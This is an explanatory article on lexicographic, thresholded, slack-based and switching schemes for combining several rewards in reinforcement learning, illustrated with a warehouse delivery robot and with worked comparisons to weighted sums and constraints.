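# Lexicographic and switching schemes for combining rewards in reinforcement learning, and what designers must know to use them

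## Several rewards for one agent: weighted sums, rankings and switches

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that a designer assigns to events, such as a point for a delivered parcel or a penalty for a crash. Standard methods use a single reward, but most practical tasks have several goals. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dam operator who wants hydroelectric power, water for irrigation and a low risk of flooding. Someone must decide how to combine the rewards for these goals, usually by multiplying each one by a fixed weight and adding the results. A designer can instead rank the rewards, so that a lower one matters only once the agent has served the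 higher ones, or write a rule that switches the agent from one reward to another during training.

### States, policies and returns

A *state* describes the agent's situation at one moment, and an *action* is a move open to the agent there. After each action the environment passes, often partly at random, to a new state and pays out a reward. A *policy* is the agent's rule of conduct: for every state it gives the probability of each action. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on a single action. The *discounted return* adds up the rewards that follow a given moment, but shrinks each one by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay, so that early rewards weigh more than late ones. The quality of a policy π is its expected return,

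$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{k+1}\right],$$

where $r_{k+1}$ is the reward that arrives after $k+1$ actions.

Learning algorithms also use two other quantities. The *action value* $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following a given policy afterwards. The *policy gradient* is the direction in which to change a policy's parameters (for example, the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to raise $J$ fastest.

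With several rewards, the agent receives a list of numbers at each step, one per objective, and each policy has a list of expected returns $J_1(\pi),\dots,J_m(\pi)$. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) points out that, unlike single returns, these lists cannot always be ordered, since one policy may be better on safety and worse on speed. The lists alone order policies only by *Pareto dominance*. A policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates make up the *Pareto front*, and choosing among them requires information that the rewards do not contain.

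An invented delivery robot in a warehouse will serve as the running example. It has two objectives and three deterministic policies to choose from.

| Policy | Probability of a shift without collision | Deliveries per hour |
|---|---|---|
| A (cautious) | 0.99 | 4 |
| B (moderate) | 0.97 | 7 |
| C (fast) | 0.90 | 20 |

Both columns are expected returns. If the safety reward is 1 at the end of every collision-free shift and γ = 1, its expected value is the probability of a collision-free shift. The delivery reward is the number of deliveries divided by the hours worked. All three policies lie on the Pareto front. A fourth policy with 0.90 and 15 would not, because C is just as safe and faster.

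### The weighted sum and its weights

A *weighted sum* turns the list back into one number:

$$J_w(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,J_i(\pi).$$

A weighted sum is very convenient because the designer can put the weights on the rewards themselves. Expected values add up, so an agent that receives $w_1r_1+\dots+w_mr_m$ at every step and maximises its ordinary return also maximises $J_w$, provided that all the rewards share one discount factor. Every standard algorithm then applies unchanged. This probably explains why linear weighting is, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), by far the most popular way to combine objectives in problems of this kind. It is also clearly the right method when the objectives can all be converted into a common unit, such as money. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine where different policies produce different amounts of several minerals. The weights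 are the prices per kilo, and the weighted sum is the money earned.

Designers have no standard exchange rate between warehouse collisions and deliveries. If the weight on deliveries is 1 and the weight on safety is $w$, policy A scores $0.99w+4$ and policy C scores $0.90w+20$. These scores are equal when $0.09w=16$, at a weight of about 178. Below that weight C has the highest score, and above it A does. B never has the highest score, because it beats A only if $w$ is under 150 and beats C only if $w$ is over about 186.

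A designer would have struggled to know about 178 in advance, partly because the number depends on the units. If deliveries are counted per eight-hour shift instead of per hour, the tipping point moves to about 1,422, though the robot has not changed. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, observe that objectives are usually measured in incomparable quantities, such as money, time and carbon emissions, and that choosing weights then takes a good deal of domain knowledge and preliminary work. *LPPG-RL* (2025) makes the same criticism and adds that weights need extensive tuning.

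The deeper difficulty is that a weight does not directly specify behaviour. A weight of 178 sets an exchange rate of 1.78 deliveries per hour for each percentage point of safety. What the robot does at that rate depends on which policies exist, and the designer usually finds out by training it. Raising the weight from 10 to 170 does not change the robot's behaviour, but raising it from 170 to 180 cuts deliveries from 20 an hour to 4. *gTLO* (Dornheim, 2022) lists such jumps, where a small change in the preference values causes a huge change in the policy, among the drawbacks of linear methods. The tipping point also moves with the environment. Suppose wider aisles raise the fast policy's safety to 0.95. The two policies then tie at a weight of 400, so a weight of 200, which used to produce the cautious robot, now produces the fast one. This is the correct response if the owner really would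 trade at that rate, but it would be an unpleasant surprise to an owner who chose 200 because it produced a cautious robot.

Hayes and colleagues point out that doubling the reward for power in a power plant need not double the output, because the relation between weights and outcomes may well be non-linear. In practice the designer guesses some weights, trains, looks at the result and adjusts, which they call "a semi-blind manual process". To show that this can miss better policies, they cite two studies of a wet clutch, a machine part that has to engage both quickly and smoothly. An early study built a single reward and got acceptable behaviour, which gave no sign that better policies existed. A later one tried several ways of combining the objectives and found policies that beat the early results. They also object that the process leaves engineers to make decisions that belong to others.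 When an engineer sets the weights for a public reservoir, each weight combines a guess about what the government wants with a guess about how the policy will respond.

### Ranking the objectives

A *lexicographic order* does without exchange rates. It ranks the objectives and compares two policies in the way a dictionary orders two words: on the highest-ranked objective first, and on the next one only in case of a tie. Policy π is better than π′ if for some objective $i$

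$$J_j(\pi)=J_j(\pi')\ \text{ for all } j<i,\qquad\text{and}\qquad J_i(\pi)>J_i(\pi').$$

This is a total order, as *Beyond the Lower Bound* (2025) notes for the simplest kind of learning problem, in which the learner repeatedly picks from a fixed set of options. It therefore settles every comparison, whereas Pareto dominance leaves many unsettled. With safety ranked first, the robot uses policy A regardless of the delivery figures.

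Even if B had a safety of 0.9899 and made 500 deliveries an hour, the deliveries would still not affect the choice. A lower objective matters only when policies tie on everything above it, and exact ties between real-valued returns are rare. *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998), one of the first papers on ranked rewards for learning agents, described the approach as most useful when a problem has several optimal solutions and the designer wants to use another criterion to choose among them. If the problem has no such ties, the designer has to create them.

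One way is a *threshold*, an absolute level of an objective above which further improvement does not count. In the version of Tercan and Prabhu, every objective except the last has a threshold $\tau_i$, and the lexicographic comparison runs over the clipped list

$$\big(\min(J_1,\tau_1),\ \dots,\ \min(J_{m-1},\tau_{m-1}),\ J_m\big).$$

With a safety threshold of 0.95, A and B both score 0.95 after clipping, while C stays at 0.90 and is eliminated. B then beats A on deliveries, 7 to 4.

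The other way is *slack*: how far below the best attainable value of an objective a policy may fall and still count as tied. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, built it into a planning method. A strict order, Wray and colleagues argued, can be "too rigid", since it forbids even a large saving in cost for a minimal risk. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define slack through a series of shrinking sets of policies. Let $\Pi_0$ contain every policy and let $\varepsilon_i$ be the slack on objective $i$. Then

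$$\Pi_i=\Big\{\pi\in\Pi_{i-1}\ :\ J_i(\pi)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'\in\Pi_{i-1}}J_i(\pi')-\varepsilon_i\Big\}.$$

The definition goes through the objectives in order and, at objective $i$, removes every policy that scores more than the slack $\varepsilon_i$ below the best remaining one. For the robot, the best safety is 0.99, so a slack of 0.03 sets the minimum at 0.96. A and B meet it, C does not, and B is again chosen because it makes more deliveries than A. When every slack is zero, the definition is the same as the strict order.

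Measuring from the best surviving policy matters because comparisons could run in a circle if any two policies within 0.03 of each other on safety counted as tied. A policy with (0.97, 7) would beat one with (0.99, 4), and a policy with (0.95, 9) would beat the one with (0.97, 7), but the one with (0.99, 4) would beat the one with (0.95, 9) on safety.

Tercan and Prabhu illustrate the two devices with a journey, where "I need to get there in 30 minutes" is a threshold and "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could" is slack. Both numbers are easy to interpret, unlike a weight of 178. To set a sensible threshold, though, the designer needs a rough idea of the *attainable level*, the best value that any policy can reach in the given environment. Slack is measured from that level, whatever it turns out to be. Skalse and colleagues count this as an advantage of ranking for safety, because the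 designer can put safety first without knowing beforehand how safe the agent can get.

A *constraint* is similar to a threshold. It sets a limit that one objective must meet while the agent maximises another, as in "maximise deliveries subject to a safety of at least 0.95", which again selects B for the robot. Constraints also involve a priority, as Roijers and colleagues observe, because any policy that breaks one is worse than any policy that meets them all, however well it does otherwise. Constraints and thresholds differ when the limit is too high for any policy to meet. A constraint of 0.995 leaves the robot with no admissible policy, whereas a threshold of 0.995 clips no safety values, so the robot compares policies on raw safety and chooses A, the safest. Unlike a ranking, ordinary constraints also don't specify which objective should give way when two constraints cannot be met together.

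### Switching rules

Weighted sums, rankings and constraints all specify which policy is best, whereas a *switching rule* specifies which reward the agent trains on at a given update, trajectory, state or stage. The warehouse designer might train on the safety reward until the measured share of collision-free shifts reaches 0.95, then on deliveries, and go back to safety whenever the share drops below 0.95. The aim is the same as with the threshold, but the robot may not settle on B, because training on deliveries alone pushes it past B towards C. The outcome depends on how far it moves before the next switch.

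A switching rule can implement a ranking. In Tercan and Prabhu's training method, each update works on the highest-ranked objective that has not yet reached its threshold, in a direction meant to preserve the objectives above it. But a switch does not produce a ranking by itself, even when it is described as one. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to generate scientific ideas, describes its reward as lexicographic. The system scores each idea on nine yes-or-no criteria, five of them primary and four secondary. If the idea meets at least four primary criteria, the reward is the number of primary criteria met; otherwise, it is the total number of criteria met. An idea that meets all five primary criteria therefore earns 5, while one that meets only three primary criteria but all four secondary ones earns 7. This reverses the paper's stated principle that secondary objectives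 should be deferred until the primary ones are met.

### What changes when the agent may mix policies

The robot example so far supports the standard objection to weighted sums. On a plot of safety against deliveries, B lies below the straight line from A to C, and a weighted sum can never select such a point. Dornheim gives this as a reason for using thresholds, since linear methods reach only the convex regions of the Pareto front, the parts that bulge outwards. Roijers and colleagues make the same point with the mine. One site yields modest amounts of two minerals, and the owner likes it because it satisfies two clients, but no pair of prices would make a weighted sum select it.

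The objection assumes deterministic policies. Suppose that before each shift the robot draws policy A with probability 5/9 or policy C with probability 4/9, and keeps to it until the shift ends. Its expected results are

$$\tfrac59(0.99)+\tfrac49(0.90)=0.95,\qquad \tfrac59(4)+\tfrac49(20)=\tfrac{100}{9}\approx 11.1 .$$

The mix meets the threshold of 0.95 and makes 11.1 deliveries an hour, compared with 7 for B, so it ranks above B under the threshold. It does not dominate B, because it is somewhat less safe. A safer mix of 7/9 A and 2/9 C does dominate B, because it matches B's safety of 0.97 exactly and makes 7.6 deliveries an hour. B is therefore no longer on the Pareto front if mixing is allowed.

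| Rule | Deterministic policies only | Mixing allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on safety below about 178 | C | C |
| Weight on safety above about 178 | A | A |
| Strict order, safety first | A | A |
| Threshold or constraint at 0.95 | B, 7 deliveries | 5/9 A and 4/9 C, 11.1 deliveries |
| Slack of 0.03 | B, 7 deliveries | 2/3 A and 1/3 C, 9.3 deliveries |

Roijers and colleagues show in general that for any policy under the surface spanned by the weighted-sum solutions, some mixture of those solutions dominates it. A designer who accepts mixing therefore needs only the deterministic policies that weighted sums can find. However, the weighted sum does not determine the mixing proportions. At the tipping weight, A, C and every mixture of the two score 180, and at any other weight the best choice is pure A or pure C, so something else, such as a threshold, has to set the 5/9.

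The answer therefore depends on whether mixing is acceptable. Mixing need not be random, since a fixed rota with five A shifts and four C shifts in every nine gives the same averages. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from White (1982) that also mixes without randomness. A single state offers three actions with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). An agent that alternates between the first two actions does better on both rewards than one that always takes the third, as long as the discount factor γ exceeds 0.5.

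Designers need to know whether people care about the average over many runs or about each run. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a commuter's early days can make up for late ones if the employer only minds that the commuter is usually on time, but not if every late arrival brings a fine. A patient typically gets one course of treatment, and Roijers and colleagues doubt that choosing it by coin flip would be appropriate. Hayes and colleagues also rule out any reservoir policy that might drain the lake onto the town below, even if its other outcomes are optimal.

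In the warehouse, an insurer who pays per collision may care only about the yearly average, in which case the mix is the better policy. But a worker on the floor during a C shift faces a 10% chance of a collision, against 3% under B. If the 0.95 requirement must hold on every shift, C can't be used, which rules out the mix. The best policy is then B, which no choice of weight would have selected.

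### From 1998 to 2026

Mitten and Sobel studied ranked criteria for sequential decisions well before Gábor and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in 1998. Their example is Leibniz's ass, which stands between two plates of food and fears that someone will steal from one while it eats at the other. They cap the food reward at a threshold, the amount the animal needs to survive, and then rank food above preventing theft. All the policies that keep the animal alive can therefore tie on food, and the tie goes to the policy that loses the fewest plates. Gábor and colleagues remark that Asimov's laws of robotics are ranked in the same way, with the defence of human beings at the top.

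Mouaddib applied strict rankings to planning in 2004. In 2015, Wray and colleagues loosened the rankings by adding slack, let the order of the objectives depend on the state, and tested the result on semi-autonomous driving. By 2022, Dornheim had built a neural network that learned policies for many different thresholds together, and Skalse and colleagues had proved convergence for ranked versions of both action-value and policy-gradient methods. Tercan and Prabhu still described reinforcement learning research on ranked tasks as scarce in 2024.

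Work on ranked rewards has picked up since then. *LPPG-RL* (2025) continued the work on policy-gradient methods, and *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) applied rankings to route planning. Its algorithm handles one cost at a time and keeps only the actions within a small slack of the best for the next step. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) ranks norms above the task. Its agent first looks for the actions with the fewest expected violations and considers the ordinary task reward last.

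## Deciding whether a ranking fits the preferences

A designer can test a proposed ranking by asking whether any gain in the lower objective, however large, would justify a small loss in the higher one. If so, a strict order misstates the preference. *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) defines a lexicographic preference as one where the decision maker prefers any amount of the higher objective to any amount of the lower one.

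The question is easier to answer about a particular policy. Suppose a fourth policy, D, leaves the delivery robot parked for the whole shift. D has no collisions and makes no deliveries, so it scores (1.00, 0), and a strict order with safety first ranks it above the cautious policy A, which scores (0.99, 4). Most owners would prefer A. An owner who does accepts one collision in a hundred shifts in return for four deliveries an hour, and so has an exchange rate between safety and deliveries.

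In other settings, there may be an objective that nobody would trade off. Huang, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *SPA*, rank harmlessness above helpfulness when a language model answers questions about matters such as self-harm, because they think even a marginal loss of harmlessness can be ethically unacceptable there. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, suggest that keeping an AI system inside a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) could be a top priority, but they concede that such objectives may be less common in practice.

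### Continuity and the missing break-even point

Expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of choice under risk, contains this test as an axiom. The theory compares lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Write $p\succsim q$ if lottery $p$ is at least as good as lottery $q$, and $p\sim q$ if they are equally good. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern to work out which goals a single reward can express:

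- Completeness: for any two lotteries, $p\succsim q$ or $q\succsim p$.
- Transitivity: if $p\succsim q$ and $q\succsim r$, then $p\succsim r$.
- Independence: $p\succsim q$ exactly when $\alpha p+(1-\alpha)r\succsim\alpha q+(1-\alpha)r$, for every lottery $r$ and every $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if $p\succsim q\succsim r$, then $\alpha p+(1-\alpha)r\sim q$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

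In Bowling and colleagues' example of independence, someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Continuity means that, for any three lotteries ranked from best to worst, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a preference satisfies all four axioms if and only if each outcome can be given a single number, its utility, such that the better lottery is always the one with the higher expected utility.

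An owner who puts safety strictly first ranks a fast shift without a collision best, then a slow shift without a collision, then a shift with a collision. Suppose this owner can trade the slow, safe shift for a gamble that yields the fast, safe shift with probability α and a collision otherwise. The owner refuses at every α below 1, even 0.999999, and accepts at α = 1. No α makes the owner indifferent, so continuity fails and no single utility can represent the preference.

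In 1954, Hausner extended the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to preferences that need not satisfy continuity. In Shakerinava and colleagues' version, a preference satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if each outcome can be assigned a list of utilities $(u_1,\dots,u_d)$ such that the better lottery is always the one with the lexicographically higher expected list. The von Neumann–Morgenstern case is $d=1$. A designer who accepts these three axioms therefore has only two options, a single utility or a ranked list.

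Different lists of utilities can represent the same preference. Adding any multiple of a higher utility to a lower one leaves the preference unchanged, because the lower one matters only between lotteries that tie on the higher one. The warehouse designer can therefore leave a collision penalty in the delivery reward, but a delivery bonus in the safety reward would change the ranking.

### A framework for ranked decisions over time

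Hausner's theorem is about outcomes, but an agent collects rewards one event at a time. Bowling and colleagues point out that even the ordinary four axioms do not guarantee a usable reward. A designer could always reward the agent with the change in utility at each step, but that change might depend on the whole history. They add a fifth axiom, under which putting the same event in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a discount factor for that event. A preference that satisfies all five axioms corresponds to an ordinary reward with such a discount.

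Shakerinava and colleagues did the corresponding work for ranked utilities. They drop continuity and add *memorylessness*: an event that has already happened does not change which of two futures is better, unless it is a terminal event, after which all futures are equally good. Together with Hausner's three axioms, this is equivalent to a list of rewards $r(e)$ for each event $e$ and the rule

$$u(e\cdot\tau)=r(e)+\Gamma(e)\,u(\tau),$$

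where τ is the rest of the sequence and the matrix $\Gamma(e)$ takes the place of the discount factor. For a terminal event the matrix is zero. Otherwise it has positive numbers on the diagonal and zeros above it, so the future value of a higher objective can affect the present value of a lower one, but not the reverse.

None of this determines how many rewards the designer needs. For that, Shakerinava and colleagues introduce an infinitely bad outcome $o^\dagger$. Their *Safety First* axiom requires that

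$$\varepsilon\,o^\dagger+(1-\varepsilon)\,p\ \prec\ q$$

for all safe lotteries $p$ and $q$ and every $\varepsilon>0$. In words, any chance of $o^\dagger$, however small, is worse than any safe lottery. If continuity still holds among the safe lotteries, and at least two safe outcomes differ in value, then one reward can't represent the preference and two can. Every safe outcome $o$ gets the utility $(0,u'(o))$, where $u'$ is an ordinary utility, and $o^\dagger$ gets $(-1,0)$. A lottery that is safe with probability α and gives $p$ when it is safe has the expected utility $(\alpha-1,\ \alpha u'(p))$. The comparison therefore starts with the probability of safety and goes on to the utility of the safe part only if those probabilities are equal.

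A small four-step planning problem, in which leaving certain states carries a 0.1 chance of disaster, illustrates the result. Under the best policy, the agent goes left from one state because left is safer, and gives up a high reward on the right. From another state, both directions are equally safe, so the agent goes right for the reward.

Two features of this model deserve a check before a designer adopts it. The utility of a safe event that does not end the run is

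$$u(e\cdot\tau)=\big(u_1(\tau),\ (1+u_1(\tau))\,r(e)+\gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau)\big),$$

and $1+u_1(\tau)$ is the probability that the rest of the run stays safe. A delivery therefore counts only to the extent that no collision follows. Deliveries before a crash do count if the designer simply ranks two separate returns, as in the robot's table of policies. All disasters also have the same utility, $(-1,0)$. If the designer counts every collision as $o^\dagger$, a scratched shelf is exactly as bad as an injured worker, and the robot would accept any risk of injury to avoid a slightly larger risk of a scratch. The axiom fits only if the designer reserves $o^\dagger$ for events that really are equally and infinitely bad.

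### When one large weight is enough

The claim that no single reward suffices is about preferences over all lotteries, including lotteries that no policy could produce in a particular warehouse. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler, single reward may be enough for a specific task in a known and fixed environment.

With finitely many policies it always does. Let $R$ be the range of the lower objective, and let $g$ be the smallest nonzero gap between two policies on the higher one. If π is safer than π′, its weighted score is higher by at least $wg-R$, which is positive whenever

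$$w>\frac{R}{g}.$$

For policies A, B and C, deliveries range from 4 to 20 and the smallest safety gap is 0.02, between 0.99 and 0.97, so any weight above 16/0.02 = 800 reproduces the strict order. This bound is higher than necessary because the largest difference in deliveries and the smallest gap in safety belong to different pairs of policies. Any weight above about 186, the highest tipping point for any pair (B and C), is enough for the full order. At a weight of 180, the robot already uses A but ranks C above B, which would matter if A became unavailable.

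A designer who knew the returns of all three policies would have little need to train the robot. The bound of 800 requires less knowledge, but it still depends on the smallest gap, which depends on the environment. A designer who chose a ranking because the exchange rate was unknown would therefore face much of the same problem when setting a weight to imitate that ranking.

If the robot may mix policies, the gaps in safety can also be arbitrarily small. A mix of A and C can be only slightly less safe than B, by any margin however small, and still make about half a delivery more per hour, so no weight preserves the order of all mixtures. However, A still scores highest at every weight above 178, because moving any share of shifts from A to C lowers the score. The same reasoning applies to any decision process with finitely many states and actions and one discount factor. Such a process has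 finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so a large enough weight selects the lexicographically best one.

With continuous actions, even a very large weight on safety can fail to reproduce a strict order that puts safety first. Suppose the robot drives at a fraction $x$ of its full speed, with a safety of $1-0.1x^2$ and $20x$ deliveries an hour. The strict order selects $x=0$. With a weight $w$ above 100 on safety, the weighted score $w(1-0.1x^2)+20x$ is highest at $x=100/w$. The robot therefore drives at an eighth of full speed if the weight is 800 and at a hundredth if it is 10,000, but it doesn't stop at any finite weight.

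Very large weights also make learning harder, because they multiply the noise in the higher-priority objective. At a weight of 800, the safety part of the score for one shift is either 800 or 0, and its standard deviation is about 80 for a policy with a safety of 0.99. Suppose two policies are equally safe and differ by one delivery an hour. Even if delivery counts had no noise, the robot would need about 50,000 shifts under each policy before the difference in score reached two standard errors. At a weight of 186, it would need about 2,700. If the robot estimates the two objectives separately, collisions add no noise to the delivery estimate.

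### Turning ranked logical goals into a single reward

In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Lexicographic Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2021) worked out how to choose such weights for goals written in logic. An ω-regular objective is a yes-or-no requirement on an endless run, such as "visit fields 1 to 4 again and again" or "never enter a dangerous field". The ranked objectives are the probabilities of meeting each requirement.

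1. The designer translates each requirement into an automaton, a small state machine that follows the run and marks some steps as accepting. The run meets the requirement if accepting steps keep recurring forever.
2. A tracker records which automata have had an accepting step since the last reset.
3. The agent gets an extra action, "cash in", which resets the tracker. With probability ζ the run then continues, and with probability 1 − ζ it ends and pays the sum of the weights of all the recorded requirements.

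If ζ is close to 1, the expected reward is close to the weighted sum of the probabilities of meeting each requirement. A standard algorithm such as Q-learning, which learns action values from experience, can then maximise it.

For the weights, let $p_{\min}$ be the smallest nonzero difference that any two strategies show in the probability of meeting a requirement. It is above zero because the construction needs to consider only finitely many strategies. Hahn and colleagues set the lowest weight $f_k$ to 1 and every other weight to at least

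$$f_i\ \ge\ \Big(1+\frac{1}{p_{\min}}\Big)f_{i+1}.$$

If two strategies first differ on requirement $i$, the better one gains at least $p_{\min}f_i$ there and loses at most the sum of all the lower weights. Since $p_{\min}f_i\ge p_{\min}f_{i+1}+f_{i+1}$, the gain offsets a total loss on requirement $i+1$ and still leaves at least $p_{\min}f_{i+1}$ to offset losses on the remaining requirements. Repeating this argument down to the last requirement shows that the better strategy scores higher by at least $p_{\min}$.

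The weights grow quickly. With $p_{\min}=0.02$, three requirements need weights of at least 2,601, 51 and 1. With $p_{\min}=0.01$, the highest-ranked of five requirements needs a weight of about 104 million.

Hahn and colleagues rule out having the agent compare the separate probabilities lexicographically, because the construction can overstate each one by up to ε. Under a strict order, even a tiny error on the top requirement would outweigh every real difference further down. The weighted sum tolerates the error as long as $\varepsilon\sum_i f_i<p_{\min}$. For the weights 2,601, 51 and 1, ε would have to stay below about 0.0000075. Larger weights require more accuracy, which the designer can get only by moving ζ closer to 1, and this delays the reward.

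In the experiments, each weight was only 10 or 20 times the next one. The guarantee holds for a ratio of 10 only if $p_{\min}$ is at least 1/9, and for a ratio of 20 only if it is at least 1/19. One set of tests used a robot that cannot fully control where it stops, because each move randomly covers one or two fields. The robot was supposed to keep visiting certain numbered fields, avoid dangerous fields and recharge. The results below are the probabilities of meeting each requirement under the learned strategy.

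| Grid and ranking | Task | No danger | Recharging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4: task, safety, recharging | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4×4: safety, task, recharging | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5×5: task, safety, recharging | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4×7: task, safety, recharging | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4×7: safety, task, recharging | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 4×7: task first, then safety and recharging with equal weights | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

These values match Hahn and colleagues' earlier analysis of the grids, so the modest weights were evidently large enough here. But the evidence comes from small problems. The largest in the 2021 tests had 11,448 states, and the agent stored its action values in a table rather than a neural network.

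The last row comes from the 2023 article, which also allows weights within a level of the ranking. The row shows how a designer can apply the opening test to one pair of objectives at a time. Compared with the strict ranking on the same grid, the robot loses 0.25 on safety and gains 0.75 on recharging. A designer who would accept that trade should not rank safety strictly above recharging, though the task can still rank strictly above both.

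### The objection that exact ties are rare

The main objection to a strict order is that exact ties are rare. A lower-ranked reward matters only when the higher ones tie, so a designer who ranks safety first, then deliveries, then battery life may in effect have trained the robot on safety alone.

How far this is true depends on the top objective. Ties are common when many policies reach the same ceiling, such as a probability of 1. On the 5×5 grid, the robot can complete its task with certainty and still has room to stay out of danger and recharge. Hahn and colleagues also tested a spotlight that had to settle in the border cells of a grid and keep hitting a moving object, and they report that many strategies meet both requirements. But if every small change in behaviour slightly changes the value of the top objective, as in the example of continuous speed, there may be no ties. Before choosing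 a strict order, a designer should therefore ask whether several quite different policies could achieve the best value of the top objective.

Learning from samples makes the problem worse, because two policies that tie will almost never have equal estimates. A small slack solves this. Skalse and colleagues prove that their action-value method converges to a lexicographically best policy if, among other conditions, the slack is positive but smaller than the smallest difference between action values. They acknowledge that the designer generally can't know this limit beforehand. For any larger slack $t$, they prove only that the eventual loss on each of the two highest objectives is at most $t/(1-\gamma)$. With a slack of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that loss could be as large as one point of return. The bound does not cover lower-ranked objectives.

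A slack that only absorbs estimation error does not answer the objection, because the lower objectives still matter only where there are true ties. To give them more influence, the designer needs a larger slack, such as the 0.03 that let the warehouse robot use B instead of A, or a threshold such as 0.95. Both work, but by using either one the owner concedes the point of the opening test and accepts a real loss of safety in return for deliveries. The preference is then a limited willingness to trade rather than a strict priority, and the designer has to supply a number for the limit.

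### Ranking compared with constraints

A designer who has to supply a limit anyway might prefer to write it as a constraint, which makes the problem a constrained Markov decision process (Szepesvári, 2020, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*).

Ranking rewards and imposing constraints lead to different kinds of policy. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite decision process with strictly ranked rewards always has a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and is best from every starting state. They call such a policy uniformly optimal. Ordinary single-reward problems also have such a policy, but under constraints the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts.

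Suppose that, on average, at most 5% of the robot's shifts may end in a collision. Driving fast carries a 10% risk of collision in a narrow hall, while a wide hall is safe at any speed. If every shift starts in the narrow hall, the robot can't always drive fast there. If half of the shifts start in the wide hall, the average risk of driving fast everywhere is exactly 5%, so the robot may drive fast in the narrow hall too. The right speed in one hall depends on how often shifts start in the other. With safety ranked first, the robot drives slowly in the narrow hall in both cases.

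A designer can require the limit to hold from every state, but this makes the problem harder. *Uniformly Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki) describes this kind of learning problem as known to be hard, and *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming With Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (Chang, 2025) still treats as important the question of when a uniformly optimal policy exists under constraints.

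Shakerinava and colleagues explain the difference by the axioms each scheme violates. Strict rankings violate only continuity, while constraints also violate independence. For example, under a safety limit of 0.95, the robot's policy A is better than policy C because C breaks the limit. Independence would then require A to be better than a mix of 5/9 A and 4/9 C. But the mix is better than A, because it just meets the limit and makes 11.1 deliveries an hour against A's 4. A threshold of 0.95 on expected safety produces the same reversal. A designer who replaces a strict order with a threshold therefore cannot count on a deterministic, uniformly optimal policy.

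The theorem assumes a discount factor below 1 on every objective, so it does not cover the Safety First model, which does not discount the probability of disaster. The result probably extends to tasks that always end. In endless tasks, the designer may have to discount safety, which makes a late disaster count for less than an early one.

Rankings and constraints also differ when a limit can't be met. Shakerinava and colleagues compare them on a path-planning problem in which the shortest route crosses an unsafe region. Ranking risk first gives the path around the region, and so does a constraint that allows zero risk. With a positive risk limit, or a penalty added to the path length, the best path cuts through the region to save distance. If every path carried some risk, the zero-risk constraint would have no solution, while the ranking would still give the least risky path.

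In the 4×4 grid, a designer who required both completing the task and avoiding danger with probability 1 would learn that no strategy meets both constraints. If the task is ranked first instead, training produces a robot that is certain to enter a dangerous field eventually, and the procedure reports no failure. If the best attainable level of the second objective might be unacceptable, a ranking needs a separate minimum below which the owner will not use the robot.

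## Setting the order, the thresholds and the slack

Someone has to specify the details of a ranking before training on it can start. For the warehouse robot, this only meant putting safety before deliveries and choosing one number, such as a threshold of 0.95 or a slack of 0.03. Most systems have more objectives, and each one requires further choices.

### What the designer has to supply

Suppose the warehouse owner now has five objectives, in this order: avoid injuring people, avoid damaging goods, make deliveries, save battery and drive smoothly.

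| What the designer supplies | Example for the robot | Where it can come from |
|---|---|---|
| A list of objectives and a measure for each | Whether a scratched shelf counts as damage | Law, safety standards, incident records |
| The rank of each objective | People before goods | Law, the owner, past choices |
| Its attainable level | The best share of injury-free shifts that any policy reaches | A trial run that trains on this objective alone |
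| The scale of its reward | Collisions per shift or per hour | The reward code and the discount factor |
| The acceptable loss | Three damaged parcels in a thousand | The owner, an insurer, a regulator |
| Whether the ranking holds in every state | Recharging before deliveries when the battery is nearly empty | People who know the site |

With k objectives there are k! strict orders and k − 1 thresholds, because the lowest-priority objective is open-ended and needs none. Five objectives therefore give 120 orders and four thresholds. A designer can sort the five objectives by answering at most seven questions of the form "which of these two matters more?" There is no such shortcut for thresholds, and trying five values for each of the four would mean 625 combinations for a single order. The count grows further with several agents, and Tercan and Prabhu cite a multi-agent study that resorted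 to a heuristic for adjusting the thresholds.

With five objectives, a ranking with thresholds has four free numbers, and so does a weighted sum, because doubling all the weights doesn't change which policy is best. The ranking also requires the designer to choose an order for the objectives.

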